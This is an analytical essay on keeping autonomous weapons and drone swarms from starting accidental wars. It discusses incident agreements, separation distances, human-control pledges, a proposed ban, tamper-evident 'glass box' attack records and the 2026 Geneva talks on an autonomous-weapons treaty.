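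A hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Governments sometimes refuse to talk to show anger, which makes contact least reliable in the kind of crisis Altmann and Sauer had in mind. A line between duty officers would be more dependable than a call between ministers if both sides tested it every day and answering it had no political meaning.

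### An incidents agreement for machines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other and sometimes aimed their weapons in mock attacks. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for such encounters without limiting how many ships or weapons either navy had. Governments could adapt these rules for a similar agreement on autonomous systems, which Horowitz and Scharre proposed in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

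| Rule of 1972 | Possible rule for autonomous systems | What it would restore |
|---|---|---|
| Watch from a distance that avoids collisions | Stay outside the range of the other side's weapons | Time |
| Do not aim weapons at passing ships | Do not fly mock attacks or point targeting radars at the other side | Time, because fewer alarms need checking |
| Use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby | Signal when a swarm is changing formation or withdrawing | Contact |
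| Announce dangerous activities three to five days ahead | Announce swarm exercises | Independent information |
| Meet every year to discuss incidents | Meet every year and compare recordings | Contact |

Advance notice is independent information because it does not come through the sensors. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch should have reached officers this way.

Captains could see whether the other ship kept its distance, so each navy could check compliance with the naval agreement for itself. A treaty on software lacks this advantage, but most of the rules for drones would share it. The drone rules would need exact distances, however, because a program can't interpret a phrase like "well clear" with common sense as a captain can. If the minimum distance is 5 kilometres, an opponent who wants to provoke or test the other side can fly at 5.1 kilometres without breaking the rule.

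Annual meetings can also stop when relations are bad. The United States and China have discussed encounters at sea under a 1998 agreement, but China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024.

### Keeping automated forces apart

Keeping forces farther apart gives both sides more time to check before they act. Suppose drones fly at 50 metres per second and carry missiles with a range of 3 kilometres. If two swarms stay at least 6 kilometres apart, an attacker has to fly for at least a minute before it can fire. A person could use that minute to look at a second sensor, call a superior or move the swarm back. If the gap is only 3 kilometres, the attacker can fire immediately. Longer-range missiles require a wider gap.

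North and South Korea agreed to such a rule in writing in September 2018, promising to keep drones 10 to 15 kilometres from the line that divides them. Five North Korean drones crossed the line in December 2022, and the agreement collapsed over the next year and a half. The rule did not prevent a crisis, but South Korea was able to detect the breach with radar, whereas an inspector could not detect a forbidden line of code.

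Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement among the leading powers that would limit or rule out encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and bar attacks by such weapons on nuclear forces. They thought it would address the risk of escalation but take away so much military capability that no country with the weapons would accept it. Their view may be too pessimistic for a rule that applies only in peacetime and during a crisis. A force that stays 20 kilometres back until war begins can still use all its drones in the war. It would be somewhat less ready for a first strike, but the agreement should reduce that readiness.

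### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most widely shared promise is to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and China have each made it. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over such decisions, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. The statement is not a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide for inspections.

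The promise only requires that a person make the decision to launch. A president who personally decides to launch with three minutes left and a warning from one computer is still keeping it. Governments can also still use AI in the warning system, and the promise does not apply to conventional drones.

Later steps are less firmly documented. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Such a channel could restore contact after a mistaken clash if military officers can use it within minutes. If it connects technology ministries that exchange reports weeks later, it may help engineers fix faults but will not help in a crisis.

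Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. If it exists, it would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but an officer who approves 180 names an hour, or one every 20 seconds, would still count as involved.

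### The case for a ban

Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding treaty that would prohibit deploying and using autonomous weapons but not restrict the technology itself. Their model was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which protects soldiers' eyes while allowing lasers for other military and civilian purposes. They saw an opportunity in 2017 because, although some countries were ahead in the technology, there was not yet a clear division between haves and have-nots. They expected companies to welcome a ban, since 116 leaders of AI and robotics firms had urged the United Nations that August to do more on arms control.

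A ban on attacks without human approval would restore a person's authority to stop an attack. It would restore the time to check only if all likely opponents obeyed it, because each side could then wait for its own people to decide without losing to a faster machine. It would not by itself give those people independent evidence, so a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" would have to specify what they must be able to see.

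Altmann and Sauer considered two options besides the agreement among leading powers and rejected both. They thought a moratorium, a temporary halt to development and deployment, would be too easy to break because so much of the technology also has civilian uses. They expected a voluntary code of conduct to encourage compliance with the laws of war but do nothing for stability. They were right about the code, because a swarm that shoots down another over the sea by mistake could start a war even if it harms no civilians.

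Altmann and Sauer's objections to the other two options also count against a ban. A ban is as easy to break as a moratorium if the difference lies in software, and the leading powers would have to give up more capability than under a limit on encounters between swarms. Altmann and Sauer argued that a ban offers enough benefits to make governments put real effort into verification, but events since 2017 have not borne out that political hope. A permanent ban does have one practical advantage over a moratorium, because companies and armed forces cannot prepare for its end.

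### Glass-box records

Treaty inspectors can usually measure something. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off, which differed because the missiles had different warhead arrangements. No comparable instrument exists for AI. A drone that waits for human approval may look exactly like one that does not, and Altmann and Sauer noted that the difference might be one checkbox on a screen. No government would let rivals read its weapons software, and even if one did, it could change the software back within minutes of the inspection.

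They therefore proposed checking what a weapon had done. Every relevant weapon would have a "glass box", a recorder whose own hardware and software anyone can examine. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Mark Gubrud and Altmann and works in four steps.

1. When someone or something orders an attack, the system saves the data from just before that moment, including the selection of the target and the command to engage. The country that owns the weapon keeps this record secret.
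2. The glass box computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. Nobody can work out the record from the hash.
3. The glass box stores the hash with the exact time of the command.
4. If another country suspects a violation, the owner gives the encrypted record to an international organisation, which computes the hash again. If the two codes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

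Because the record includes the data that passed between the weapon and its operators, it could reveal a token check as well as a missing one. An investigator could find that an officer approved 40 attacks in a minute, or saw only a recommendation. The record can survive even if a drone destroys itself, because a weapon under human control has a link to a control station, which can store the data.

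A matching hash proves only that the record has not changed. A government could write a program that imitates an operator pressing a button, and the glass box would preserve the false approval. The government could also keep a secret stock of drones without glass boxes. Investigators look at the records after the event, so the scheme deters cheating but cannot interrupt a fight that lasts two seconds.

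The records might be more useful for showing a rival that a clash was a mistake, a purpose that Altmann and Sauer did not emphasise. A government could, for example, share the few seconds of data in which its software misread a flash of light, and the hash would show that nobody had invented the explanation afterwards. Governments would hesitate to reveal how their sensors work, but in a crisis they may prefer doing so to going to war.

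### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed a treaty mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the laser protocol. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. When Altmann and Sauer wrote, 19 governments supported a ban. A group of government experts has a mandate for 2024 to 2026, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), to "further consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding what kind it would be.

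The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. The report is public, but the account of the negotiations comes from the Washington Post, which relied on three people with knowledge of the talks and on documents it had seen. On the last day, according to Xinhua's summary, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of requirements that weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. They did this behind closed doors, with the UN cameras off. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Yu (2026) reports in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* that the final round of editing lasted 15 hours.

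Among the deleted passages, the requirement for human review was the closest to a double-check. It would have given someone the authority to stop, though it would not have guaranteed independent evidence. Despite the cuts, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The main question at a review conference in Geneva in November was whether to begin those negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traced how the wording became weaker.

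| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
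| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an "instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write the text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and had earlier insisted on balancing humanitarian concerns against national defence. Most governments that took part disagreed, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward".

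Both sides of this dispute argued mainly about whether the laws of war are adequate and said little about accidental war. Stop Killer Robots complained that the outcome delays a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban could save many lives but would still allow two swarms to shoot at each other. To address Altmann and Sauer's concern, a treaty would also have to cover weapons that attack other machines, probably with an exception for close-range defence against missiles, an option Gubrud and Altmann had considered.

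Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could use the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and a 2025 draft already called for work "with a view to future negotiations". Or a group of willing countries could write its own treaty, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, but it made mines less acceptable, and many countries destroyed their stocks.

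The absence of those three would matter more for accidental war. A country that gives up mines protects its own civilians whatever its neighbours do, but a swarm that waits for human approval is safe only if the opposing swarm waits too. Any pause therefore has to include the governments most likely to face each other with such weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, so the two countries now have no such limits even on weapons that inspectors can count. Rules about distance, notice and signals would restrict them less than a ban, and each side could see for itself whether the other was complying.
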